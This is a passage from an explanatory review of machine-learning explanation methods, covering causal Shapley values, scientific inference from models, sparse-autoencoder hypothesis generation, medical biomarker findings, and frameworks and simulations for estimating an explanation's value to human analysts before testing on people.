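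*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes another calculation, for analysts who know how the inputs affect one another. It fills in the missing admissions with the value they would have if somebody set the drug count to 1. If additional drugs cause admissions, for instance through side effects, this value is 0.9 and the scores are 1.1 and 0.9. If admissions lead to more prescriptions, or if severe illness causes both, changing the drug count would not change admissions, and the scores are 2 and 0. The model and the correlation are the same in all three cases, so the analyst has to get the causal structure from somewhere else.

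### When a model supports a conclusion about the world

Even a well-chosen explanation describes only the model. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) set out what else must hold before a scientist can draw a conclusion about the world. They distinguish a model audit, in which an analyst checks a model against what she already knows, from scientific inference, in which she hopes to learn something from the model. They think several rounds of auditing should come before inference.

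In a simple linear model, a scientist can read a finding from a single coefficient. The individual weights of a neural network have no such meaning, so Freiesleben and colleagues propose treating the whole model as an approximation of the best possible predictor. When a model is trained to minimise squared error, the best predictor is m(x) = E[Y | X = x], the average outcome among cases with the same inputs. An explanation can help with a scientific question only if the best predictor and the distribution of the inputs would be enough to answer it.

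Their example is a researcher who wants to know how students' mathematics grades relate to their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20. She trains a neural network on all the attributes in a dataset from Portuguese schools. It has a mean squared error of 8.9, against 16.0 for a linear model that uses only the Portuguese grade. Her question is about E[Y | Xₚ], the average mathematics grade at each Portuguese grade. She can get this from the best predictor by averaging its predictions over students with that Portuguese grade:

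E[Y | Xₚ] = E[m(X) | Xₚ].

She does the same with her network. Few students have very low or very high grades, so she adds copies of the data with the Portuguese grade shifted by up to three points. She considers this realistic because teachers grade inconsistently. The resulting curve rises clearly between grades 8 and 17.

This curve differs from the true one for two reasons. She averages over a limited number of students, which causes estimation error, and her network is not the best predictor, which causes model error. Model error is much larger in this example. To measure it, she retrains the network on resampled data and records how much the curve moves. The curve is stable between grades 8 and 17, but outside that range the true value could be far from it. This check assumes that the training method would find the best predictor on average, which she can't test.

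Most analysts with someone else's model can't take this step. The health researcher can calculate the estimation error of an asthma curve, but she can't retrain the discharge model, so she doesn't know how different the curve would have been if the vendor had trained on other patients. The narrow band she can draw would make the curve look more certain than it is. Comparing predicted and actual readmissions, which is on her list of questions, would tell her more.

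The sampling conditions are just as demanding. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that all cases are drawn independently from the same population. The discharge model does not meet this condition, because the calls to asthma patients have stopped since its training period. The analyst must also use realistic cases, so for questions about association Freiesleben and colleagues recommend methods that preserve the correlations between inputs, and criticise the common practice of shuffling one input while leaving the others unchanged. An auditor can use unrealistic cases, since she may want to know how the model behaves on them.

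A model trained on observed data represents associations. If students with better Portuguese grades also do better in mathematics, it doesn't follow that tutoring in Portuguese would raise their mathematics grades. Freiesleben and colleagues allow causal conclusions in a few situations. In one, the inputs cause the outcome and are causally independent of one another. In another, the inputs other than the one being studied satisfy the backdoor criterion, which roughly means that they account for every common cause of the studied input and the outcome and include nothing that the studied input affects. An ordinary partial dependence plot shows the average prediction as the analyst changes one input for everybody. If the model also predicts well enough, the plot then shows that input's causal effect.

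This plot breaks the correlations between inputs, as interventional Shapley values do. The rule of breaking correlations to study the model and keeping them to study the world therefore holds for associations, but not for every causal question.

The health researcher's question about home visits is also causal. No explanation of the discharge model can answer it, because the visits happen after the model makes its prediction.

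Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model for inference when inputs are easy to collect and outcomes are not, for example because the outcomes have not happened yet. If the analyst can calculate the answer more reliably another way, they recommend that instead.

### Finding a fault in a model of clinical notes

Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, used SHAP to look for a fault in a language model. They trained BioClinicalBERT, which was developed on medical text, to predict next-day discharge from doctors' notes. Their data covered 1,956 records of planned spine surgery, and the patient went home the next day in 438 of them.

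SHAP gave high scores to words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc". Doctors had often written their plans into the notes, so the model could repeat a decision that someone had already made. The team replaced such words in the training notes with a blank marker and retrained the model. They left the test notes as they were:

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of patients (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.88 | 0.85 |
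| Share of next-day discharges found | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Share of predicted discharges that were correct | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Brier score (squared error of the probabilities; lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The retrained model missed more discharges, but its probabilities were more accurate. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the explanation. The team blanked a word only if it had a high SHAP score and was on a list of discharge terms they had written in advance. They did not test blanking every word on the list, which would not have required SHAP. They acknowledge that they did not try blanking random words either, so the improvement might come from hiding words in general.

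The note selection may also have created part of the problem. The paper describes the input as notes from the day of surgery, but for patients who stayed longer, its stated rule excludes only notes from the day before discharge onward. If notes from the days between surgery and that cutoff were included, the rule itself would have made phrases like "discharge tomorrow" common among patients discharged the day after surgery and rare among the others.

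Whether a model should use words about a surgeon's plan depends on what the model is for. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow should want the model to use them. In a study of which patients recover quickly, the plan gives away the answer. Cho and colleagues recognise that some of the language they removed was legitimate planning, and that their method can't distinguish it from a leak.

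### Generating hypotheses from a model's features

Other researchers explain models to learn about the outcome. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding concepts in text that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A general-purpose embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and an SAE splits these numbers into features. A Lasso then selects the features that best predict the outcome. For each selected feature, a language model compares texts that activate it strongly with texts that activate it weakly and describes how they differ. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines which mention surprise get more clicks.

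A feature may predict clicks even though its description does not, if the description is poor. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much predictive power the description can lose. For an outcome between 0 and 1, let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature or concept. Then

S(description) ≥ S(feature) − d, where d = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(P(no concept), P(feature inactive)).

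Recall is how often the described concept is present when the feature is active, and precision is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. Suppose a feature separates texts by 0.30, recall and precision are both 0.9, and the feature and the concept are each absent from 95% of texts. Then d is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, so the description must separate texts by at least 0.19.

They tested the hypotheses on texts held out from the earlier steps, including about 4,400 pairs of headlines. A language model marked which texts matched each description, and a regression checked whether the marks predicted the outcome. Because they tested 20 hypotheses per dataset, they required a p-value below 0.0025 instead of the usual 0.05. Across headlines, restaurant reviews and US congressional speeches, 45 of 60 hypotheses passed, against at most 24 for each of three other methods. Headlines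 that mentioned surprise or shock did better, and headlines that asked the reader a question did worse.

Many of the hypotheses also added to earlier research. In a larger run on the speeches, 33 of 100 hypotheses were significant, and 28 of those stayed significant after the team controlled for 300 phrases that an earlier study had linked to one party or the other. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, the earlier study had found that Democrats say "oil companies" more often, while the new hypothesis was that they criticise oil companies.

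The final test does not use the SAE. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same team, points out that once a concept is in words, anyone can label the data for it directly. If a feature is unreliable, the hypothesis will probably fail the test, so the error does less harm than in a task that relies on the feature itself. The paper uses this to explain why SAEs can be good at suggesting unknown concepts even though simpler methods have often beaten them in tests on language models, where the concept is known in advance.

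A concept that passes the test predicts the outcome, but the reason may be uninteresting. The news site showed readers one of two headlines at random, so a difference in clicks was due to the headlines. But two headlines usually differ in several ways, and the one that mentions surprise may also be vaguer or more personal.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) address a related problem in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. They cite earlier work in which mentions of national parks predicted a speaker's party. National parks are not a partisan issue, but states differ widely in how much public land they have, and they also differ in which party they elect. Held-out speeches from the same Congress would confirm the pattern without revealing its cause.

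Their solution lets the researcher name the variables that might mislead her, such as state or policy area, and looks for differences within each group. One of their methods subtracts the group's average from both the features and the outcome before the Lasso selects anything, and gives small groups more weight. In artificial datasets where the relevant topics were rare, its hypotheses scored 0.53 out of 1 for matching the true differences, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary Lasso. This method fails when a difference reverses direction between groups, so another lets each feature have a different effect in each group. On congressional speeches and transcripts of mathematics lessons, experts rated the hypotheses from these methods as more useful than those that only the ordinary Lasso produced. The researcher still has to think of the right variables. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured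 Data* (2025) concentrates on the statistics instead, and combines generating very many hypotheses with formal tests designed for such large numbers.

### Findings from medical and biological models

The largest medical application so far is *Glyph* (2026), in which Holland, Kumar and colleagues analyzed abdominal CT scans, radiology reports and laboratory results from 41,628 patients. They trained SAEs on existing models' internal representations of data from 14,652 patients at one site and obtained 4,285 features. They then tested each feature for an association with each of 141 diseases that patients might develop one to four years later. This required 604,185 tests, so they accepted an association only if its p-value was below about 8 in 100 million. They found 4,463 such associations, involving 397 features.

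The team then tested the same list on other patients without retraining anything. They reproduced 69.3% of the associations in a separate group at the original institution and 74.3% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, they could test only the features from scans and reports, and 54.7% of those associations were reproduced. For example, each standard deviation increase in a feature for cirrhosis was associated with 1.64 to 2.55 times the odds of later liver cancer across the four groups.

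Doctors already know that cirrhosis can lead to liver cancer, so this result is more of a check on the method than a discovery. To see whether Glyph added anything, Holland and colleagues compared its ten best features for each disease with the ten best markers from published research. In the held-out patients, 64.8% of Glyph's associations reproduced, compared with 41.2% of those for the published markers, and Glyph's were somewhat stronger after adjustment for other factors. Published markers are a better baseline than most studies of explanations use. Reproduction at other hospitals makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out causes that all the hospitals share. For instance, very ill patients everywhere tend to have more drains and tubes, and some of the features detect these.

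Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes a smaller project that led to a more surprising hypothesis. The company, which develops interpretability methods, examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Instead, nine SAE features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

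Goodfire tested the idea without the original model by training a logistic regression on 11 measures of fragment length from 81 people and applying it to 25 people from a different study. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. A similar model based on methylation scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.29 to 0.79. The intervals overlap so much that this is weak evidence that fragment length works better than methylation, but there is reasonable evidence that fragment length does better than chance. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. Larger studies are under way.

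Work on models of single cells shows why causal claims need a separate experiment. Kendiukhov applied SAEs to two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. His *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) reports that 29% to 59% of the features matched entries in databases of known biology, but that the models held little information about which genes control which others. His *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares effects traced through the features with experiments that suppress individual genes. The traced effects had the right direction 56.4% of the time, not much better than chance. He concludes that the models had learned which genes tend to be active together, rather than which genes cause changes in others.

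## Estimating what an explanation could add before testing it on people

The health researcher wants to know whether the discharge model relies on the old asthma pattern. An explanation could help her answer this because the question is about the model. Before anyone recruits participants for an experiment, she can estimate the most an explanation could help. If that maximum is very small, she can skip the experiment. Otherwise, she can judge the size of any measured gain against that maximum.

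### Writing a question as a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) turn an analyst's question into a decision task with four parts. The states are the possible truths. Here, either the model relies on an artefact (it rates asthma patients as low-risk because of phone calls that have since stopped) or it does not. The actions are the analyst's options, which are to declare an artefact or to declare that there is none. The utility u(a, s) is the score for taking action a when the true state is s. The researcher gives 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prior is the probability of each state before she looks at any evidence. She puts the probability of an artefact at 0.3, perhaps because colleagues found similar faults in three of ten comparable models.

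The framework measures everyone against an ideal reasoner. This imaginary analyst knows how often each piece of evidence turns up in each state, works out the probability of each state by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The ideal reasoner's average score with evidence V is

R(V) = E[maxₐ E[u(a, s) | V]].

No real analyst with the same evidence can do better on average.

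### From guessing to full evidence

With no evidence, the ideal reasoner answers "no artefact" every time and scores 0.70. Suppose that the full evidence, including the vendor's documents, patient records, predictions and the model's output for made-up patients, points to the right answer 90% of the time, and that each kind of evidence is equally reliable whether or not there is an artefact.

| What the ideal reasoner has | Best score | Gain over guessing |
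|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.70 | – |
| An explanation that is right 65% of the time | 0.70 | 0 |
| An explanation that is right 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Full evidence, right 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The second row may look like a mistake, since an explanation that is right 65% of the time is better than a coin toss. When it points to an artefact, the probability of one rises from 0.30 to

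(0.3 × 0.65) / (0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.35) = 0.44.

When the explanation points the other way, the probability falls to 0.19. Both figures are below one half, so the best verdict is "no artefact" either way. The explanation gives the researcher some information, but it has no value for this decision because it never changes what she should do.

The 65% explanation could be worth something if she scored errors differently. Suppose she decides that missing an artefact is worse than raising a false alarm, and scores a miss at −1. She should then declare an artefact whenever its probability is above one third. Her best score without evidence is 0.40, from always declaring "no artefact". With the explanation it is 0.545, because she now acts on the warning.

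An analyst who is unsure of her utilities can repeat the calculation for many of them. With two states, each utility function reduces to a threshold, the probability at which the best action switches. Guo, Ustun and Hullman suggest calculating the value at every threshold and keeping the lowest value. This test is so strict that even the researcher's full evidence would fail it, because that evidence never makes her more than 80% sure of an artefact and so has no value to someone who acts only at 90%. She would learn more by calculating the value across the range of thresholds she considers reasonable.

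### Three values of an explanation

The framework defines the theoretic value of explanation as the best score with full evidence minus the best score with none, which is 0.20 here. This value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, no explanation can help much and the analyst should choose a different task. For a particular explanation, we can split this value into the part the explanation provides by itself (0.05 for the 75% explanation) and the part the analyst would still have to get from other evidence (0.15).

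The human-complementary value measures how much an explanation could add to what analysts already work out unaided. To estimate it, researchers collect verdicts from analysts who have no explanation, give only those verdicts to the ideal reasoner, and subtract the resulting score from the score with full evidence. If the unaided analysts are right 72% of the time, the value is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18.

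An explanation can add more to the analysts' verdicts than it is worth alone. Suppose the 65% explanation and the analysts make their errors independently. The best policy is then to declare an artefact only if both indicate one. This policy correctly declares an artefact for 0.3 × 0.72 × 0.65 = 0.14 of all models and correctly declares none for 0.7 × (1 − 0.28 × 0.35) = 0.63 of them. The total is 0.77, so an explanation with no value of its own adds 0.05 to the analysts' accuracy. The 75% explanation would bring the total to 0.81. An explanation would add less if it tended to fail on the same models as the analysts.

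The behavioural value is the change in real analysts' scores when they receive the explanation. If the 75% explanation moves them from 0.72 to 0.74, they gain 0.02. That is a tenth of the possible 0.20 and about a fifth of the 0.09 that an ideal reasoner would gain by combining their verdicts with the explanation. Comparing the gain with these benchmarks shows that the explanation contains useful information the analysts are not using, which the small gain alone would not show. Training or a better display might help.

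### Why an ideal reasoner does not need the explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman also prove a proposition that seems to leave explanations with nothing to do. If a method computes an explanation z from a case's inputs x and the model's prediction ŷ, the ideal reasoner scores the same with or without it:

R(x, ŷ, z) = R(x, ŷ).

The reason is visible in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a state s as

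p(s | x, ŷ, z) ∝ p(z | x, ŷ, s) · p(x, ŷ | s) · p(s).

The inputs and the prediction already determine the explanation, so the first factor is 1 in every state and has no effect. LIME's random sampling makes no difference, because the randomness is independent of the state. Similarly, a prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs.

Real analysts cannot extract everything that a patient's record implies, so an explanation may still help them by making some of that information easier to use. Expecting it to help means assuming that people fall short of the ideal in a way the explanation can correct. For example, they may take in only part of the evidence, or reach sensible beliefs and then choose the wrong action.

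The proof assumes that the state affects the explanation only through the inputs and the prediction. This is true if the researcher wants to know whether a particular patient will return, because the model is the same whatever the answer, but not if the unknown is a property of the model. Suppose a patient with asthma has a predicted risk of 8%. A model with the artefact might give her 8% because it takes off 7 points for asthma, while a model that ignores asthma might give her 8% because she is young and has never been in hospital. The ideal reasoner may be unable to tell the two models apart from the record and the prediction alone, in which case the probability of an artefact stays at 0.3 and the score at 0.70. An interventional SHAP value for asthma would be negative if the model uses the diagnosis and zero if it does not, so in this simplified case it would raise the reasoner's score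 from 0.70 to 1.

Another form of the proposition applies if the researcher can run the model as often as she likes. SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search need only black-box access, so an ideal reasoner who had the model's output for every possible record could calculate their results. These explanations would therefore save the researcher work but add no evidence. In the example above, she could settle the question by deleting the asthma diagnosis and running the model again. A sparse autoencoder can still add evidence, because it uses the model's internal activity, which may differ between two models that always produce the same outputs.

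The exception also changes the ceiling, which the framework sets at the best score anyone could achieve from the inputs. In an audit of a model, the inputs may contain no information about which model produced the prediction, so an analyst with an explanation could score above that ceiling. The researcher's figure of 0.90 is a true ceiling only because her full evidence includes all the information the explanation could give her.

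### Scoring earlier experiments against the benchmarks

These scores have to be calculated from cases where the true answer is known. Almost every patient record or text is unique, so a naive calculation would let the ideal reasoner memorise the answers and score perfectly. Guo, Ustun and Hullman avoid this by sorting similar cases into groups. They accept a grouping only if the reasoner's score on new cases is less than 0.01 worse than its score on the cases used to form the groups.

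They first illustrate the method with hospital data. A doctor sees a chest X-ray and decides whether to order an invasive test for a heart problem. The utility is 1 for testing a patient who has the problem, 0 for testing one who does not, and 0.5 for not testing. The theoretic value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without evidence, so there is room for an explanation to help. Similar past cases carried more information by themselves than LIME or SHAP scores, but all four kinds of explanation carried far less than the full evidence. The explanations also added little to the doctors' decisions, although a set of rules applied to radiology reports stood in for those decisions.

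The team then reanalysed two experiments with real participants and ran its own audit. Lai and Tan's participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Bansal and colleagues' participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, with one of four kinds of explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of the words the model weights most | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
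| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Deceptive reviews | Heatmap of random words | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Sentiment, books | Four kinds | 0.00 to +0.01 | all within −0.01 to 0.02 |
| Sentiment, beer | Four kinds | −0.02 to 0.00 | all within −0.03 to 0.01 |

The benchmarks help explain why the two experiments had such different results. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and their unaided verdicts captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left a lot for an explanation to add. In the sentiment task, almost none of the explanations contained information missing from people's own judgements. Guo, Ustun and Hullman argue that their method would have predicted the null result. That is plausible, but they knew the results before doing the analysis, and two experiments are too few to test the claim well.

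The random heatmap does not show which words the model used, yet it produced a gain of 0.07, and its interval overlaps with that of the real heatmap. Most of the benefit may therefore not have depended on which words were highlighted. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) suggests a reason. In this experiment and several like it, the model was much more accurate than the people, so an explanation could raise accuracy just by persuading them to accept the model's recommendations. This would count as uplift, but the same persuasion would be harmful with a worse model.

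The audit is closer to the researcher's problem, because the unknown is a property of the model. The team trained one small language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test text, they picked one of the two models at random and had it continue the text. They asked whether the model that wrote the continuation had been trained on toxic comments. The explanation consisted of written descriptions of the one to five most important SAE features.

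The audit used another language model, Qwen3-14B, as the analyst, so it did not directly test people. Qwen's accuracy did not improve with one or two features, and rose by 0.02 with three, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five. The ideal reasoner's score stopped rising after three features, which carried nearly all the available information. The fourth and fifth features still helped Qwen, so it had evidently not made full use of the first three. Qwen's instructions also differed slightly, because it was told to act as a security analyst only when it was given features.

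The team chose the model at random, so the input text alone gives no information about the answer, and the proposition does not apply. Their estimate of the ceiling is probably still valid, because their procedure sorts cases by explanation and prediction before grouping them by text, so the ceiling includes the information from the features.

### What a reader has to know already

The ideal reasoner knows how every piece of evidence relates to the truth. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) consider a person who knows nothing about the subject. They distinguish understanding the model, understanding the task, and recognising when the model is wrong. They also separate emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as sorting articles by topic, people already know the right answer and the model imitates them. In a discovery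 task, such as predicting readmission, people do not know the answer.

They argue that an explanation derived only from the model can improve a person's understanding of the model. But once the person has seen the prediction, it can't improve their understanding of a discovery task or of the model's errors unless they bring some intuition about the subject. By intuition they mean any relevant knowledge or belief, correct or not. The argument treats the prediction as the model's best guess, so an explanation derived from the model contains no further information about the truth. A person without intuitions can then do no better than follow the prediction, which means that the person and the model together can't outperform the model alone.

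Their example is an alien who sorts news articles without understanding human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but cannot judge whether the model should. A human reader can, because she knows what basketball is.

Intuition can help a reader judge whether an input is relevant and whether its effect has the right direction, but it can also mislead. In the data on deceptive hotel reviews, the model treated "Chicago" as a sign of deception. The pattern was real, because crowdworkers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to name the city instead of a particular street. Most readers would still dismiss it as an error. Readers who work out the reason learn something about the task, but the explanation makes readers worse at the task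 if they reject the prediction because the word looks irrelevant.

Chen, Feng and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people used a person's age and education to judge whether that person earned more than $50,000. Everyone saw predictions and explanations that the team had made up. For 106 participants, the team renamed the inputs "feature A" and "feature B" so that they couldn't rely on their usual intuitions. These participants agreed with the predictions 71% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw the real names.

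Another comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Among 70 participants who believed that education matters more than age and that both raise income, agreement was 91% when the explanation highlighted education and the prediction fitted their beliefs. Agreement was only 7 points lower, at 84%, when the predictions were the same but the explanation highlighted age. The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it shows that intuitions influence how people use explanations but does not test the theoretical claim.

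The theory fits the researcher's problem well. She can read the asthma curve without medical knowledge, but she needs some to recognise the artefact.

One remedy is to add outside information to the explanation. Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest including the model's error rate, such as how often it is right when "Chicago" is an important word. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILIV-SHAP, a method that uses past cases to estimate how much a prediction could improve on people's unaided decisions and shows how much each input contributes to that improvement. In an online experiment, people who received these scores along with ordinary SHAP scores reduced their errors more than people who received SHAP alone or no explanation. The method requires a record of human decisions and true outcomes, which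 the researcher does not have for her question.

### Whether an explanation has to be checkable

Fok and Weld propose a simpler rule for cases where a person makes a single decision with advice from a model. They argue that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. In their main example, a model says that a maze has a way out, and a person has to decide whether the model is right. Without an explanation, she must trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the explanation shows the path, she can check it in seconds.

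Verification can help even if the model is usually wrong. Suppose a model classifies only 10% of images correctly, but its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept those answers and classify the rest themselves, for an overall accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

The same form of explanation can allow verification in one task but not in another. If a model answers the question "Where was Einstein born?" and highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights several words of praise, the reader can't confirm the label, because the reviewer may go on to pan the film. Even in the maze, a path can only confirm that there is a way out, since one that runs into a wall doesn't prove that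 there is none.

To support the rule, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They look for complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better than either alone. In five cases they judge that the explanation allowed verification, and all five achieved complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, so did participants who saw only the model's recommendation and its confidence. These results fit the rule well, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and the results were already public. Judges who had not seen the results would have made a better test.

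Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the rule. They argue that verifiability matters only if an explanation works by revealing the answer directly, and that explanations can help in other ways. For example, a doctor who learns that the model is often wrong about a certain kind of patient can't use this to verify any prediction, but she knows when to rely on her own examination. Fok and Weld do accept that an explanation can expose an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer model that highlights something outside the lung. They think such cases are rare, because models often make mistakes for plausible reasons and are sometimes right for bad ones.

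Part of the dispute comes from different measures of success. The heatmaps for deceptive reviews raised people's accuracy by 0.10, so they had behavioural value. Fok and Weld count the same experiment as a failure because people with heatmaps still did worse than the model alone. Their rule is a good guide to when a team will beat its model, but it is less convincing as a general condition for usefulness, since an explanation can improve an analyst's work without meeting that standard.

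They also exclude debugging and auditing from their claim, so it does not cover the researcher's question. Checking is still valuable to her, and often easier than for a doctor, who may have to wait a month to find out whether a prediction was right. Given an explanation that asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk from 15% to 8%, the researcher can change the record, rerun the model and check the effect immediately.

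### Training an algorithm to take the test

An ideal reasoner's score is an upper limit, and people may score far below it. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a more practical screening method called SimEvals (simulated evaluations), which replaces the participants in a planned experiment with a learning algorithm. The researcher first generates many questions with known answers, each with the information a participant would see, including the explanation. She then trains an algorithm to answer the questions from that information and tests it on new ones. She repeats this for every explanation method and for a baseline without explanations. If the algorithm does no better with a method's explanations than without any, she drops that method and tests the others on people.

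The team compared SimEvals with human results on three tasks. The first, forward simulation, was to predict the model's output. In the second, participants saw a piece of furniture with its predicted price and said whether that price would rise if the furniture were longer. The third asked whether a model's training data contained the fault from the study by Kaur and colleagues, in which missing ages had been replaced by the average of 38. The human results for forward simulation come from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. For the other two tasks, the team recruited 20 crowdworkers per condition, who answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions.

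| Task | Information | Algorithm | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors (a short rule for each prediction) | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether a longer item would cost more | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect filled-in ages | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
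| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

When the algorithm did much better with one method than another, people did too, but small differences did not hold for people. In the furniture task, the algorithm did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. The algorithm also often scored 100% when people scored below 70%. Its accuracy is therefore useful for roughly ranking methods, but not for predicting how well people will do.

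In the simulations, the algorithm detected filled-in ages only 63% of the time when it saw a single record with its SHAP scores, and it needed at least a hundred records to become almost perfect. The team therefore gave people in the experiment plots of a thousand records at once. The experiment also included a comparison with people who had no explanation, which the study by Kaur and colleagues lacked. It showed that plots of SHAP or GAM scores help people find this fault, at least when they know what kind of fault to look for and have practised. The experiment did not test a simple count of ages, which would also reveal too many people aged 38.

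In forward simulation, the inputs fully determine the model's output, so the proposition's ideal reasoner would score 100% without an explanation if it knew the model. The SimEvals algorithm had to learn the model from examples, and it scored only 89% after 1,000 of them. With LIME, it scored 94% after only 16. An explanation that adds no information in principle can thus make a task much easier to learn. But the LIME display also included the simple model's prediction, which nearly gives away the answer. With the weights alone, the algorithm scored 96% after 1,000 examples.

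The main danger of screening is that it may discard an explanation that helps people only because they have knowledge the algorithm lacks. A clinician would notice at once that a curve that drops for asthma is a problem, but an algorithm would treat it like any other curve unless its training examples had taught it otherwise. Screening can also pass an explanation that does not help people, because an algorithm can use patterns that no person would see. SimEvals do not check whether explanations are faithful, so a misleading explanation passes if it happens to predict the right answer.

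### Simulations of real fraud analysts and other participants

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried SimEvals on a task with professional users. In an earlier experiment, fraud analysts had reviewed online purchases using a model's score and, in some conditions, LIME, SHAP or a similar method, TreeInterpreter. The measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better.

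| Information | Simulated analysts | Real analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Model score only | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 0.071 | 0.100 |
| With SHAP | 0.081 | 0.097 |
| With LIME | 0.103 | 0.116 |

No explanation produced a statistically significant improvement for the simulated or the real analysts. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence for SimEvals, but it is weak because each simulation was tested on only 500 purchases and the margins of error were too wide to rule out a worthwhile gain. The comparison between methods is also uneven because each condition used different purchases. The fraud model by itself lost 0.164 on the purchases in the LIME condition but only 0.102 on those in the TreeInterpreter condition, so LIME's poor result may reflect harder cases.

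The simulation predicted the real analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the fraud model's own score did. Its ranking score was 0.68 to 0.73, depending on the explanation, compared with 0.70 to 0.73 for the fraud model's score (0.5 is chance).

A language model might be a better substitute, since it has general knowledge that an algorithm trained from scratch lacks. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) had 14 language models that can also read images repeat adapted versions of five human experiments. They compared the resulting rankings of the explanations with those from the human experiments, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.65 across models and experiments, and GPT-5 mini had the highest average at 0.88.

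These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the five experiments ranked only three conditions, and half of all random orderings of three items have a correlation of at least 0.5 with the true order. In one of these three experiments, 70 healthcare professionals used different explanations to improve a model. Some language models reproduced its ranking exactly, but the rankings from Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had a correlation of −0.5 with it. The average also leaves out a second version of one experiment, a text task that the language models did so well without explanations that explanations could add little. In two of the five experiments, the outcome was people's stated willingness to follow advice or watch a film, not their performance on a task.

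Kenny and colleagues explain that a language model may overestimate or underestimate human scores and still rank two explanations correctly, if its errors for them differ by less than the true gap between them. In the experiment on teaching people about blood alcohol, the average human scores were 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%. The gaps are only about two points, so even a small difference between the model's errors could reverse the order. Simulated participants are therefore most reliable when one explanation is much better than another, and the same is true of SimEvals.

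The researcher has only one discharge model, so she cannot train an algorithm on it, but she could adapt the task with the filled-in ages. A programmer could use public hospital data to train several hundred readmission models and give 30% of them training data from patients whose asthma care later stopped. An algorithm could then learn to spot those models from a curve, from SHAP scores or from all the evidence together. Its accuracy with each would give her rough estimates of the 0.75 and 0.90 in the example. She could rely on these estimates more if the planted artefacts closely resembled the real asthma pattern.

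## Testing explanations with human analysts

An explanation's behavioural value is the change in real analysts' scores when they receive the explanation, so measuring it requires an experiment with people. The same explanation can look helpful, useless or harmful depending on what the comparison group sees, which task people do and how the experimenters score that task.

### What the comparison group sees

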